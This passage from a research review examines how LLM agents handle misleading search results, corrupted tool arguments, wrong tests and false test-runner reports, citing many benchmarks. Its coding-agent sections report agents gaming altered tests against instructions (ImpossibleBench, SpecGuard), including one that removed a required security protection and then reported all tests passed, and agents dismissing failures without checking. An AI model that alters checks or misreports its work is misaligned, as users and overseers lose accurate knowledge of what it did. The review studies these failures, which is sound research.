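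| GSM8K, school word problems (accuracy) | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. In every row, the agent scored lower with misleading evidence than with no evidence, so it would have been better off without the bad tools. The first and last columns alone would show only that bad tools lower the score.

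In the HotpotQA rows, the misleading tool returned an off-target paragraph after every search. Zhang and colleagues also tried more believable evidence, taken from related articles that did not contain the supporting facts, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored only 9.5. When only the first search went wrong, it scored 39.1, close to the 44.8 it scored with correct evidence.

These scores don't measure how often agents believed something false. With misleading evidence, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 steps, so it probably ran out of steps on many questions before answering. Its score of 2.8 may therefore reflect unsuccessful searching more than belief in the misleading evidence.

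The calculator test, in the last row, was a small pilot with 100 problems. The calculator shifted whole numbers by roughly 10 percent and returned the same wrong value whenever the agent repeated an expression. Unlike the single error in the carpet example, these errors could build up. If three successive multiplications are each 10 percent too high, the final result is 33 percent too high, because 1.1³ is 1.331. In the mathematics test by Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, where each problem had at most one transient fault, two Claude models solved about three quarters of the problems. Those models are stronger than Qwen2.5-7B, so the persistence of the calculator's errors explains only part of the difference.

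### Predicting failure from the first search

Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could predict from the first tool call that a run would fail. They trained a logistic regression on features such as the word overlap between the question and the search result, the length of the agent's first thought, and the number of hedging words in that thought. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

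The predictor's AUC was 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B. The runs included both good and bad tools, so a predictor could score well just by recognising an off-topic search result. Without the off-target paragraphs, the AUC fell to about 0.75 for both models. When the researchers applied the Qwen predictor to runs in which only the first search was wrong, its AUC was 0.516, barely better than guessing. The first result predicts the outcome poorly if later searches can correct it.

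Zhang and colleagues also report that corrupting only the first search caused a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B but had little effect on GPT-4o. The Qwen result is hard to reconcile with its score of 39.1 in the test where later searches worked. The two tests may have used different kinds of wrong evidence or different measures of success.

Longer first thoughts and more hedging words were associated with failure rather than recovery. Hedging may not cause failure, since bad evidence could cause both. But an agent can write that a result seems doubtful and then base its next search on that result, so developers can't assume that an agent that sounds cautious will act cautiously.

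### When rejecting bad evidence helps

An agent that rejects a wrong result still needs another source for its answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA with correct evidence but 2.9 with none, so ignoring a bad search result could raise its score very little. Qwen2.5-7B was better able to answer without evidence.

Zhang and colleagues tried two simple repairs on runs in which 30, 50 or 70 percent of the search results were corrupted. One was a sceptical prompt that warned the agent that tools may be unreliable. The other drew two results for each query and passed one on only if their words overlapped enough. Otherwise, the agent received a message that there were no results.

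The second repair never let a corrupted result through to Qwen2.5-7B, but it also blocked many correct ones. If a share q of results is corrupted, both draws are correct with probability (1 − q)², which is 49, 25 and 9 percent when q is 30, 50 and 70 percent. The filter accepted 51, 23 and 8 percent.

A rough calculation shows why this helped one model and hurt the other. Let g, b and m be a model's scores with good evidence, no evidence and misleading evidence. Blocking a corrupted result gains b − m, and blocking a correct one loses g − b. A correct result meets a corrupted partner with probability q, so:

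change in score ≈ q(b − m) − q(1 − q)(g − b)

For Qwen2.5-7B, b − m is 17.6 and g − b is 22.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, they are 2.8 and 36.2. The table compares the predicted and measured changes in F1.

| Corrupted results | Qwen, filter: predicted | Qwen, filter: measured | Llama, filter: predicted | Llama, filter: measured | Qwen, sceptical prompt | Llama, sceptical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
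| 30% | +0.6 | +0.5 | −6.8 | −1.7 | +4.9 | +3.2 |
| 50% | +3.2 | +3.6 | −7.7 | −3.3 | +2.9 | +4.6 |
| 70% | +7.6 | +5.9 | −5.6 | −4.8 | +5.7 | +1.4 |

The formula assumes that a single search decides each run, so the close match for Qwen is partly luck, and the predicted losses for Llama are too large. It still predicts the correct sign in all six cases. Llama could benefit from this filter only if the filter blocked at least 13 corrupted results for every correct result it blocked.

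Zhang and colleagues call such repairs "fallback-limited". To test this idea within one model, they split the questions by whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer them without a tool. At 70 percent corruption, the filter raised success by 27.4 points on the 73 questions that Qwen could answer and lowered it by 1.3 points on the other 227. The benefit on the first group is clear, but the loss on the second could easily be due to chance.

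Even an agent with a good fallback may not use it. In a follow-up, *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that returned paragraphs meant for other questions. When asked, the models called these results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, but most models kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, yet it chose to answer at that point on only one. When the researchers forced it to answer there, it got 114 right. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) describes similar behaviour in agents that inspect images. They often noticed that a corrupted image did not match their request, then used up their remaining calls asking for more.

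Telling the models how many steps they had did make the smaller ones answer, but mostly on the last step. Forcing an answer after five useless results in a row worked better for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose average success across six patterns of search failure rose from 50.1 to 59.8 percent. The right number of useless results to allow depends on the tool, since stopping after five will sometimes end the search just before the tool recovers.

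An agent can also recover by starting again, which removes the wrong value from its history. In the test by Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, restarting after the agent detected a fault led to the right answer in all 81 graded attempts. The fault in their test was temporary, however, and a permanently broken tool would return the same error after a restart.

### A wrong argument in the first call

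An error can also enter through the input to a tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (which first appeared as AgentProp-Bench), silently changed one argument of the agent's first call. For example, if the agent requested the weather in London, the tool received a request for Manchester instead. The tool then correctly returned Manchester's weather, which did not answer the agent's question. The agent could recover by noticing this and repeating the call, because Gurram changed only the first one.

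Gurram compared runs of the same task by the same model with and without the wrong argument, using simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. A program checked which calls ran and whether the answer matched what the correct call would have returned.

| Runs compared | Pairs | Wrong without the change | Wrong with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 points |
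| The changed run made calls, all without input errors | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% | 44.7 points |

In the second row, models solved 277 tasks without the change and failed 186 of them (67.1 percent) with it. Across all pairs, 286 tasks went from solved to failed. In 157 of these, the agent never made the call with the correct argument.

The first row understates the effect, because many runs never executed a call that could carry the error. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 changed runs and often invented a result instead. Its error rate was already about 95 percent without the fault, so the small increase does not show that the model resisted it. The second row selects runs by what happened after the change, so it describes those runs but does not cleanly estimate the effect of the change.

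The measured increase depends heavily on the grader. It was only 2.5 points on the same 1,085 pairs when a panel of three language models graded the answers. The panel compared each answer with a short description of the task that did not contain the correct values, so it could not distinguish London's temperature from Manchester's. Earlier versions of the study reported that errors propagated with a probability of about 0.62. Gurram has withdrawn that figure because the scoring behind it partly defined propagation as a wrong final answer.

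### Why one error can be harmless or disastrous

Persistence explains the gap between 39.1 and 4.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, and it fits ToolMaze, where agents recovered more often from transient faults than from permanent ones. It can't explain why Gurram's agents solved two thirds fewer tasks after a single wrong argument.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, found an even larger effect from one false article. They built a small artificial internet of 15,476 articles about invented people and events, and removed any question that GPT-5 could reliably answer without searching. They then put one convincing false article at the top of the results for the first search. Although true articles remained available and agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent.

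The table shows how much of their fault-free performance agents kept in these tests. The measures differ, so only the large gaps mean much.

| Test | Model | What was wrong | Answer available from memory | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | three models | one tool return | sometimes | 88% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | first search | sometimes | 87% |
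| Gurram | several models, runs without input errors | one argument | almost never | 33% |
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | one article | almost never | 28% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | every search | sometimes | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | every search | about half the time | 4% |

A single error did little harm on HotpotQA, where agents usually had to search more than once and sometimes already knew the answer. Gurram's agents could not already know an invented patient's medication, and they had little reason to repeat a call that had returned a plausible value. In the artificial internet, the truth appeared in several articles, but agents rarely searched further when sources conflicted. The false article was also written to deceive, so it was probably harder to reject than a broken tool's output.

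Further evidence helps only if the agent looks at it before relying on the wrong value. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an airline booking tool that reported a successful change without making it. Looking up the reservation would have revealed the error. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before using the report in all 29 of its runs, and relied on the false report in only one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30 runs and relied on the report every time. Across five models, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, but they had already seen the evidence against it in only 17 of those. In another 27, the agent saw the evidence later, and in 26 of these it had dropped the false claim by the end, though it might already have told the customer that the flight was changed.

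In another of their tests, the tool returned a reservation whose return flight was dated before the outbound one. Agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs, even though both dates were in the same record.

The timing of an error may also matter. Wang and colleagues found that faults in the middle of a task hurt most models more than early or late faults did. They suggest this is because agents are more cautious at the start and have fewer choices left at the end, but did not test this explanation.

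Stronger models do better when the error is isolated and they can find or recall the correct information, as GPT-4.1 did compared with Llama-3.3-70B. That advantage can disappear when the tool keeps returning wrong results. GPT-4o scored 52.7 without evidence and 2.8 with misleading evidence, lower than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because it did not use its stored knowledge instead.

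## Coding agents given wrong tests and false execution output

The airline agents tested in the last section relied on a report that a booking had changed. Coding agents rely on similar reports all the time, because they run tests to find out whether their code works. A test gives a program an input and compares the result with an expected output, and a tool called a test runner reports a pass or a failure. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes these reports as the most common kind of feedback from running code. One system it covers, AgentCoder, revises its program until every test passes or it has made five attempts.

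Suppose a specification defines the median of an even number of values as the average of the middle two. An agent writes a function that correctly returns 2.5 for 1, 2, 3, 4, but one of the project's tests expects 2. The test runner accurately reports that the test expected 2 and got 2.5. The report looks like an error message, but it suggests that the agent's code is wrong and gives no sign that the test is.

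| What the agent does | Test passes | Code meets the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the function return the lower middle value | yes | no |
| Adds an exception that returns 2 for this list only | yes | no |
| Changes the test to expect 2.5 | yes | yes |
| Leaves both alone and reports the contradiction | no | yes |

Only the last response always tells the user about the problem, though an agent could add a warning to any of the others. Under the scoring rules of *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, repairing a test is legitimate if the repair preserves the task's requirements and the agent discloses it accurately.

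In this example, the agent receives a false failure, which can lead it to break correct code. A false pass can lead it to stop looking for a real bug. The same wrong test can produce both, since a buggy function that returns the lower middle value would pass it.

### Debugging with self-written tests

Agents often write their own tests, and even a small error rate per test makes it likely that at least one test in a large set is wrong. If each test is correct with probability p and the errors are independent, all n tests are correct with probability pⁿ. Ten tests that are each 90 percent likely to be correct have only about a 35 percent chance of all being correct (0.9¹⁰).

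Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models write a program and ten tests for each problem. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, 89.8 percent of the expected outputs in GPT-4o's tests were right. If the errors had been independent, 34 percent of its test suites would have been fully correct, but 59 percent were. The errors therefore clustered, with about 2.5 wrong tests in the average faulty suite. Wrong tests in the same suite can seem to confirm one another, for example when the model misread the problem once and based all of them on that misreading.

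When a program failed a test, the model had up to two rounds to repair it. In one condition, the model was told only that the program was wrong. In another, it received the details of the failure, including the expected output. In a third, it received a trace of the values that the program's variables took as it ran, with no verdict or expected output. The table gives the share of HumanEval problems solved after two rounds, scored with a much larger set of tests.

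| Model | First attempt | Benchmark's tests, details | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, details | Own tests, trace only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

Details raised every model's score when the tests were sound and lowered it when the model had written the tests itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which started with the highest score, lost the most, almost ten points.

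False failures explain much of this. GPT-4o's first program was wrong on 12.2 percent of the problems, while 40.9 percent of its test suites contained a wrong expected output. Even if every wrong program was tested against a faulty suite, a correct program would still have failed a faulty suite on 28.7 percent of the problems. At least 70 percent of the failures reported to GPT-4o in the first round must therefore have been false, and it would have done better to ignore every failure.

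A failing test is more likely to indicate a real bug on harder problems, because the model's first solution is more often wrong. GPT-4o at first solved only 46.0 percent of 450 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Two rounds with its own tests raised its score to 49.1 percent when it saw only pass-or-fail verdicts and to 48.0 percent when it also saw details. With details, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 55.8 to 49.3 percent.

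In one case, GPT-4o wrote a correct function but also wrote a test that expected 1 where the specification required 4. It rewrote the function and broke it when given the details of the failure, but kept it unchanged when given only the trace. That fits the averages, but the trace condition removed the wrong value and also added new information, so Chen and colleagues can't say which change mattered more.

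When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem instead of 10, the share of fully correct test suites fell from 59 to 48 percent, and its score after one round of detailed feedback also fell slightly.

### Passing tests and unfixed bugs

A model's own tests can also pass when the code is wrong, especially if the same misunderstanding shaped both. According to *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that write tests from buggy code can mistake the bug for intended behaviour and write tests that pass only when the bug is present.

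*To Run or Not to Run* (2026) examined repairs of real software bugs. Among the failed repairs it analysed, at least one of the agent's own test runs had succeeded in 81.2 percent of Claude Code's cases and in all of Codex's. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) found that a patch can be wrong even after it passes a test from the right file. In about half of 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, the first self-test that passed came from the file or module that held the benchmark's hidden tests. Of the patches from those runs, 28 percent still failed the hidden tests.

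*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of code that draws diagrams, warns that a false pass can make an agent stop too early. How much harm this does depends on whether the agent would have found the bug if it had continued. In one set-up in *Done, But Still Working*, 25 to 34 percent of the runs that passed a self-test did so with a faulty patch, and only 2 to 6 percent later reached a correct one. Stopping rarely lost a fix, though the false pass still gave the user unwarranted confidence in the patch.

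*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on longer tasks. In each of its 73 tasks, the agent builds one software feature in two to ten stages. Hidden tests check every stage, but the agent isn't shown the results.

| Last self-test of the stage | Share of stages that passed the hidden tests of new behaviour |
|---|---|
| Passed | 52.7% |
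| Failed | 45.2% |
| All stages, including those with no clear result | 50.4% |

Self-tests were therefore almost useless for telling whether the code was right. They were least reliable after a stage had gone wrong, when only 24.5 percent of the stages that ended on a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests. Wang and Wu's team also looked at 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In all 60, the agent's tests checked for the wrong behaviour, even though the behaviour the hidden test required was stated in the specifications or followed from them or from the existing code.

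Unlike the models of 2025, these agents did not usually accept a failing test as a sign that their work was wrong. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failure, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. Some of these explanations were probably right, since nearly half of such stages passed the hidden tests. The agent could have settled whether the failure was old by running the same test on the original code, but it did so in only 23 of the 321 stages. The difference from the earlier experiment may have little to do with newer models, because Chen's team told the models to repair any program that failed, while the *FeatureArc* agents could decide when to stop.

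### Tests altered to contradict the specification

Self-written tests are wrong by accident, and often on problems that the model finds hard. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) controls the error by altering correct tests. It uses 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value, as in the median example. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a second one contradicts it, so a function would have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

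Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered suite on the original human fix and on the unrepaired code, and discarded the task if either passed. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, receiving a report of failed tests after each submission. The standard prompt told them to follow the specification, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent could therefore pass the altered tests only by breaking these instructions, and the researchers define the cheating rate as the share of runs that passed.

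| Tasks and condition | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | 76% | | |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting, looser prompt | 66% | | 55% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting, option to call in a human | 9% | 12% | much smaller drop |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | 2.9% | | |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting, loose prompt | 92% | over 85% | |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting, standard prompt | 1% | 33% | |

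The rates vary so much with the prompt and the type of task that no single figure describes a model. Stronger models generally had higher rates, and agents were more likely to pass the altered tests when the original task was easy. Allowing several submissions, with feedback, raised the average rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

These figures don't measure how often agents reported the contradiction. GPT-5 did not pass 24 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. In some of those runs it may have explained the problem, and in others it may have tried to satisfy the test and failed. The cheating rate also doesn't distinguish an agent that openly corrects a wrong test from one that hides what it did.

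Some altered tests may not contradict anything the agent was told. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) used 349 SWE-bench tasks with tests altered in the same style, and found that 51 of the altered tests concerned behaviour that the bug report did not specify. If *ImpossibleBench* also had 51 such tests and GPT-5 passed all of them, GPT-5 would still have passed about 72 percent of the rest.

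The problem persists in newer models. Biyani and Dvijotham report a cheating rate of 81 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench. In one example, an agent passed an altered test by removing a security protection the task had asked it to keep, then reported that all tests passed.

They also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether a task's tests contradicted its description, before any agent had worked on it. By majority vote over five attempts, the model missed the conflict in 39.8 percent of the altered tasks and wrongly reported one in 2.3 percent of the unaltered ones. Their own system uses a model to translate the description and the tests separately into formal logic, then checks whether they are compatible. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it missed 8.1 percent of the conflicts but gave no verdict on another 34.9 percent.

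### False reports from the test runner

In all these experiments, the test runner's output was accurate. An experiment closer to the broken calculator would use correct code and correct tests but swap "passed" and "failed" in the output. No one seems to have published such an experiment on agents that work in a code repository, though several studies come close.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) deliberately corrupts test verdicts, but uses them as training rewards rather than as information during a task. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) gives models that write tests a placebo report, which has the usual format but randomly reassigns which inputs exposed which faults. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) includes a condition in which an agent that writes programs to carry out tasks gets mismatched feedback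 after a failure. Comparing real with scrambled feedback shows whether a report's content helps, but not whether an agent would abandon correct code because of a false report.

*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gives a model buggy code and a diagnosis that blames the wrong part of it. The diagnosis must sound confident and mention something that is in the code. The CodeCrash tests, which *TREAT* (2025) describes, ask models to predict a program's output. The tests first add either comments and print statements that contradict what the program does or a false hint about the result. In both designs, the false information comes from text given to the model, not from a tool.

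A proper experiment would also need a baseline for the changes a model makes anyway, like the one in Kim's bearing test. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of self-repair in small models, includes a condition in which the model generates a new program without any feedback. For false failures, the equivalent would be to ask the model to revise correct code without telling it that anything had failed.

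False passes also occur when no experimenter plants them. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), a project's instructions contained an outdated test command. The test runner found no tests and signalled an error, but the agents had sent its output through another command to shorten it, so the system reported success. In 19 of Claude Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated instructions, this false pass was the agent's first check of its fix. It was harmless, because the outdated instructions did not change whether agents fixed the bug. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a check that passed when the program crashed, because the crashed program printed nothing and the check accepted empty output as correct.

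*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends breaking the code on purpose to see whether the tests fail. If every test still passes after someone makes the median function return 0, passing them is no evidence that the function computes the median correctly.

### Faulty tests in benchmarks and real projects

Wrong tests are common enough to have distorted a leading benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the 138.

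In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests required something the task didn't specify. The audit covered the problems that were hardest for a strong model, so the 59.4 percent fault rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16 percent, are faulty.

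Agents never see these tests, so the faults lower their scores without misleading them as they work. Faulty tests in an ordinary project would mislead them. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 cases from 2026 in which a public Python project's tests contradicted the intended behaviour. Because they searched specifically for such cases, they can't say how common the problem is.

People trust tests too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the researchers' own checking programs, 24 of which made the programs reject correct work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

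The test runner or its environment can also be at fault. *Decided or Open?* (2026) re-ran archived failures of patches that were copies of the known fix. Of the 71 that reached a verdict, 68 passed both times, so the original failures were mostly errors in the test set-up. According to research cited in *AgentAssay* (2026), 2 to 16 percent of test failures in large projects come and go without any change to the code.

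However, most failures are real. When *Decided or Open?* re-ran 160 other failures, 147 failed again and 5 passed. An agent with no particular reason to doubt a failing test in an established project should suspect its own code first.

### Obedience or belief

A calculator's output of 21 is information for the agent, but a test that expects 2 also works somewhat like an instruction. An agent that changes its median function to return 2 may believe that 2 is correct. It may also know that the specification requires 2.5 and assume that the user cares more about the tests. That assumption is not absurd, because some software does define the median as the lower middle value (Python's standard library has a separate function for it). The final code looks the same in both cases, but an agent with a false belief needs better evidence, while one that is deferring to the test needs clearer instructions.

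In the conflicting version of *ImpossibleBench*, the tests require the same call to return two different values, such as 4 and 5. GPT-5 passed 54 percent of these tasks, which it can't have done by accepting every test as correct. It passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks, and in some of those cases it may have accepted the wrong test as correct.

Another way to separate the two is to change the instructions and leave the test alone. With a stricter prompt, GPT-5's rate on LiveCodeBench fell from 92 to 1 percent, which suggests that it had mostly been doing what it thought the user wanted. But the stricter prompt also told it to examine the tests critically, so it may have noticed more contradictions as well as responding to them differently. The option to call in a human gives cleaner evidence, because the standard prompt already told agents to stop if a test was flawed, but the program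 running them kept returning failed tests and asking for another attempt. With the new option, an agent could end the run by submitting a set phrase, and GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, so being able to end the run is not enough for every model.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar effect with outdated documentation. Two agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs when one added sentence instructed them to follow the existing code wherever the documentation disagreed with it and to point out each inconsistency.

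Researchers can also get the model's own answer beforehand, as they do for the override rate. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) first asks a model a question without pressure, then repeats it with pressure towards a false answer. For the median, researchers would ask the agent for the expected output before showing it the test.

In *SpecGuard*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81 percent of the altered tasks but failed to recognise the conflict in only 39.8 percent when asked about it. If both figures cover the same tasks, it satisfied the test in at least 41 percent of them even though it could identify the conflict when asked. But the question itself may have helped the model notice, as in the accept-or-reject task of the broken-calculator experiment.

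An agent's reasoning sometimes shows that it understood a requirement its code violates. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) studies cases in which an agent considers a design that meets a requirement, then commits to one that doesn't for a reason it finds acceptable. An agent whose reasoning gives the median as 2.5 just before it writes code that returns 2 has not misunderstood the specification. If the reasoning never mentions the correct result, that is weaker evidence that the agent misunderstood, because reasoning often leaves out things that influenced the answer.

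Experimenters could also ask the same agent afterwards, as the user's assistant, for the median of 5, 6, 7, 8. If it answers 6.5, it changed the code but still accepts the correct definition of a median. If it answers 6, it has accepted the wrong definition from the test and could repeat the error in work that the test never covered.

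## Rejecting correct tool results: the cost of more doubt

An agent that trusted its tools less would accept fewer wrong values, but it would also reject more correct ones. Some agents already reject correct results without being encouraged to doubt their tools. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu et al.) studied open models trained to solve math problems by mixing written reasoning with Python code. The code executor worked properly, but the models often gave a wrong answer after it had returned the right result.

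### Correct code output, wrong answer

Xu and colleagues had a language model read more than 32,000 solutions and look for contradictions between the reasoning and the code output. It found contradictions in 40 to 60 percent of the wrong solutions, and in over half of those cases the solver stuck with its own reasoning. The researchers then counted cases of "Tool Ignored", in which the code output was correct but the final answer was wrong. Such cases made up at least 15 percent of the errors for each of four models on each of four sets of problems.

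That figure is a share of errors, not of correct results. Suppose a model solves 55 of 100 problems, which is typical of the 7-billion-parameter models in the study. Fifteen percent of its 45 errors is about 7 problems. If the code output was also correct on all 55 solved problems, the model ignored about 7 of 62 correct results, or 11 percent. Some of the 7 may be slips, because the judging model only had to decide whether the code's result was right, so a solver that miscopied a correct result would count as having ignored it.

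To reduce these errors, Xu and colleagues score how confident the model was when it wrote the code. For a block of n tokens, the score is

C = (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)^(1/n)

where mᵢ is the highest probability that the model gave to any token at position i. If C is at least 0.96, the program inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning, phrased as the model's own thought, that it should believe the result. If C is lower, the inserted sentence expresses no confidence in the code and suggests improving it or changing the approach. The model then continues from there, with no retraining.

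Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points for all eight models tested, but the gains were uneven. The four 7-billion-parameter models gained 10 to 17 points on one benchmark, Minerva, and less than 5 on three of the others. ReTool-32B had the largest average gain, but about 5 of its 7.5 points came from two small contests, where it solved roughly four more problems out of 30 and five more out of 40. Still, the score does seem to matter, since accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the model trusted every result or so high that it trusted none.

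The score C can be high even when one token is doubtful. If 49 tokens in a block of 50 have a probability of 0.99 and the other has 0.3, C is 0.967, so the program would instruct the model to trust the result even if the doubtful token was the crucial one.

It also offers no protection against a silent fault, because the model writes the code before the executor returns anything. A model would write (2 + 3) * 5 with near-total confidence. If a broken executor then returned 21, the program would prompt the model to believe it. Xu and colleagues tested only working executors, so their gains came from removing doubt that was usually mistaken.

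They have not tried the method on search either, and confidence may behave differently there. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search makes agents severely overconfident in their answers, while code interpreters bring stated confidence closer to accuracy.

### Ignored results in ToolFailBench

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures how often models call a tool and then fail to use what it returns. The benchmark has 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that need a tool, and 250 that do not. For the questions that need a tool, simulated tools return values chosen to contradict what a model probably remembers, such as a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggests about $180. The scoring treats the tool's value as correct.

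Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the result on 0.67 to 5.48 percent of the questions. Llama-3.1-70B ignored it on 11.17 percent and Llama-3.1-8B on 30.43 percent. These percentages are out of all questions, including those on which the model never called the tool. Counting only the questions with a call, the rate is about 6 percent for GPT-5.4 mini and 38 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Most models failed far more often by not calling the tool, which happened on 12 to 29 percent of the questions.

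The low rates are partly due to the instructions. The finance prompt calls the tool's return "ground truth" and instructs the model to report it even if it contradicts what the model remembers. Models still ignored results most often in finance. The median rate among the 17 models was 12.2 percent in finance and 0.7 percent in cybersecurity, according to an automatic count that sometimes counts a paraphrase as an omission. SimpleTIR, one of the mathematics models that Xu and colleagues tested, was given nearly the opposite instruction, that it could "choose to believe or not believe" the code's output.

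A share price of $247.83 looks the same to a model whether it is today's price or a silent fault. Soni's test would count reporting it as correct, while Yang and colleagues' test would count it as adopting a fault. A model that trusts all tool results equally cannot score well on both tests, so it needs some way to tell correct results from wrong ones.

Varlamov and colleagues found that the four small instruction-tuned models in MemToC failed to follow a correct tool (6.9 to 14.0 percent of the time) about as often as they kept a correct answer against a wrong tool (6.5 to 17.1 percent).

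### Why both failures occur

MemToC shows that the same model can reject some correct tool results and accept most wrong ones. Which failure stands out depends on the experiment.

Xu and colleagues tested models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length with the help of code. Such a model may already have written its own answer before the code's output arrives. Kumaran and colleagues found, using a fictitious adviser, that models are less likely to change an earlier answer when they can see it. In Yang and colleagues' code task, the model is prompted to use the executor and may not have its own answer when the output arrives.

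The models wrote their own code in both experiments, but the code carried different risks. A program for a hard geometry problem can misrepresent the problem, so the model has good reason to doubt the output even if the executor works perfectly. When a program only multiplies two given numbers, the executor is almost the only likely source of error, and it is almost never wrong outside an experiment. With search results, someone else wrote the content, and the model often has no answer of its own to compare with it.

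### Three prompts that ask for more care

Yang and colleagues tried to make six models more careful by adding one instruction to the prompt:

- Compare: identify the claim or value on which the answer depends, compare the return with prior knowledge and the constraints of the task, and answer on that basis.
- Verify: if the return conflicts with prior knowledge, make one substantially different check instead of repeating the call.
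- Disclose: if the evidence is inconsistent, tell the user what the competing claims are and which one the answer uses.

They ran each prompt with both correct and plausible wrong returns, which shows whether more doubt also leads agents to reject correct ones. In this table, "accuracy" refers to correct returns and "adoption" to wrong ones.

| Measure | Plain | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
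| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

In the code task, more care did no harm. The six models could solve about 86 percent of the problems unaided, so they could sometimes have replaced a correct result with a wrong one of their own, but they almost never did. In the search and sub-agent tasks, Compare lowered adoption the most but also lowered accuracy. The sub-agent figures are ambiguous, because a model that simply left more claims out of its summaries would score lower on both measures.

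*ToolGate* (2026) also reports that a sceptical prompt helped an agent that inspects images and did almost no harm. When a tool falsely stated that a visible object was absent, the prompt raised the agent's belief in what it saw from 0.142 to 0.461. When the tool agreed with the image, belief was 0.993 without the prompt and 0.991 with it. Doubt does harm when the tool is right and the agent is wrong, and this comparison could hardly have revealed that harm, since the agent had no reason to reject a tool that agreed with it.

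### How often a tool must fail for doubt to pay

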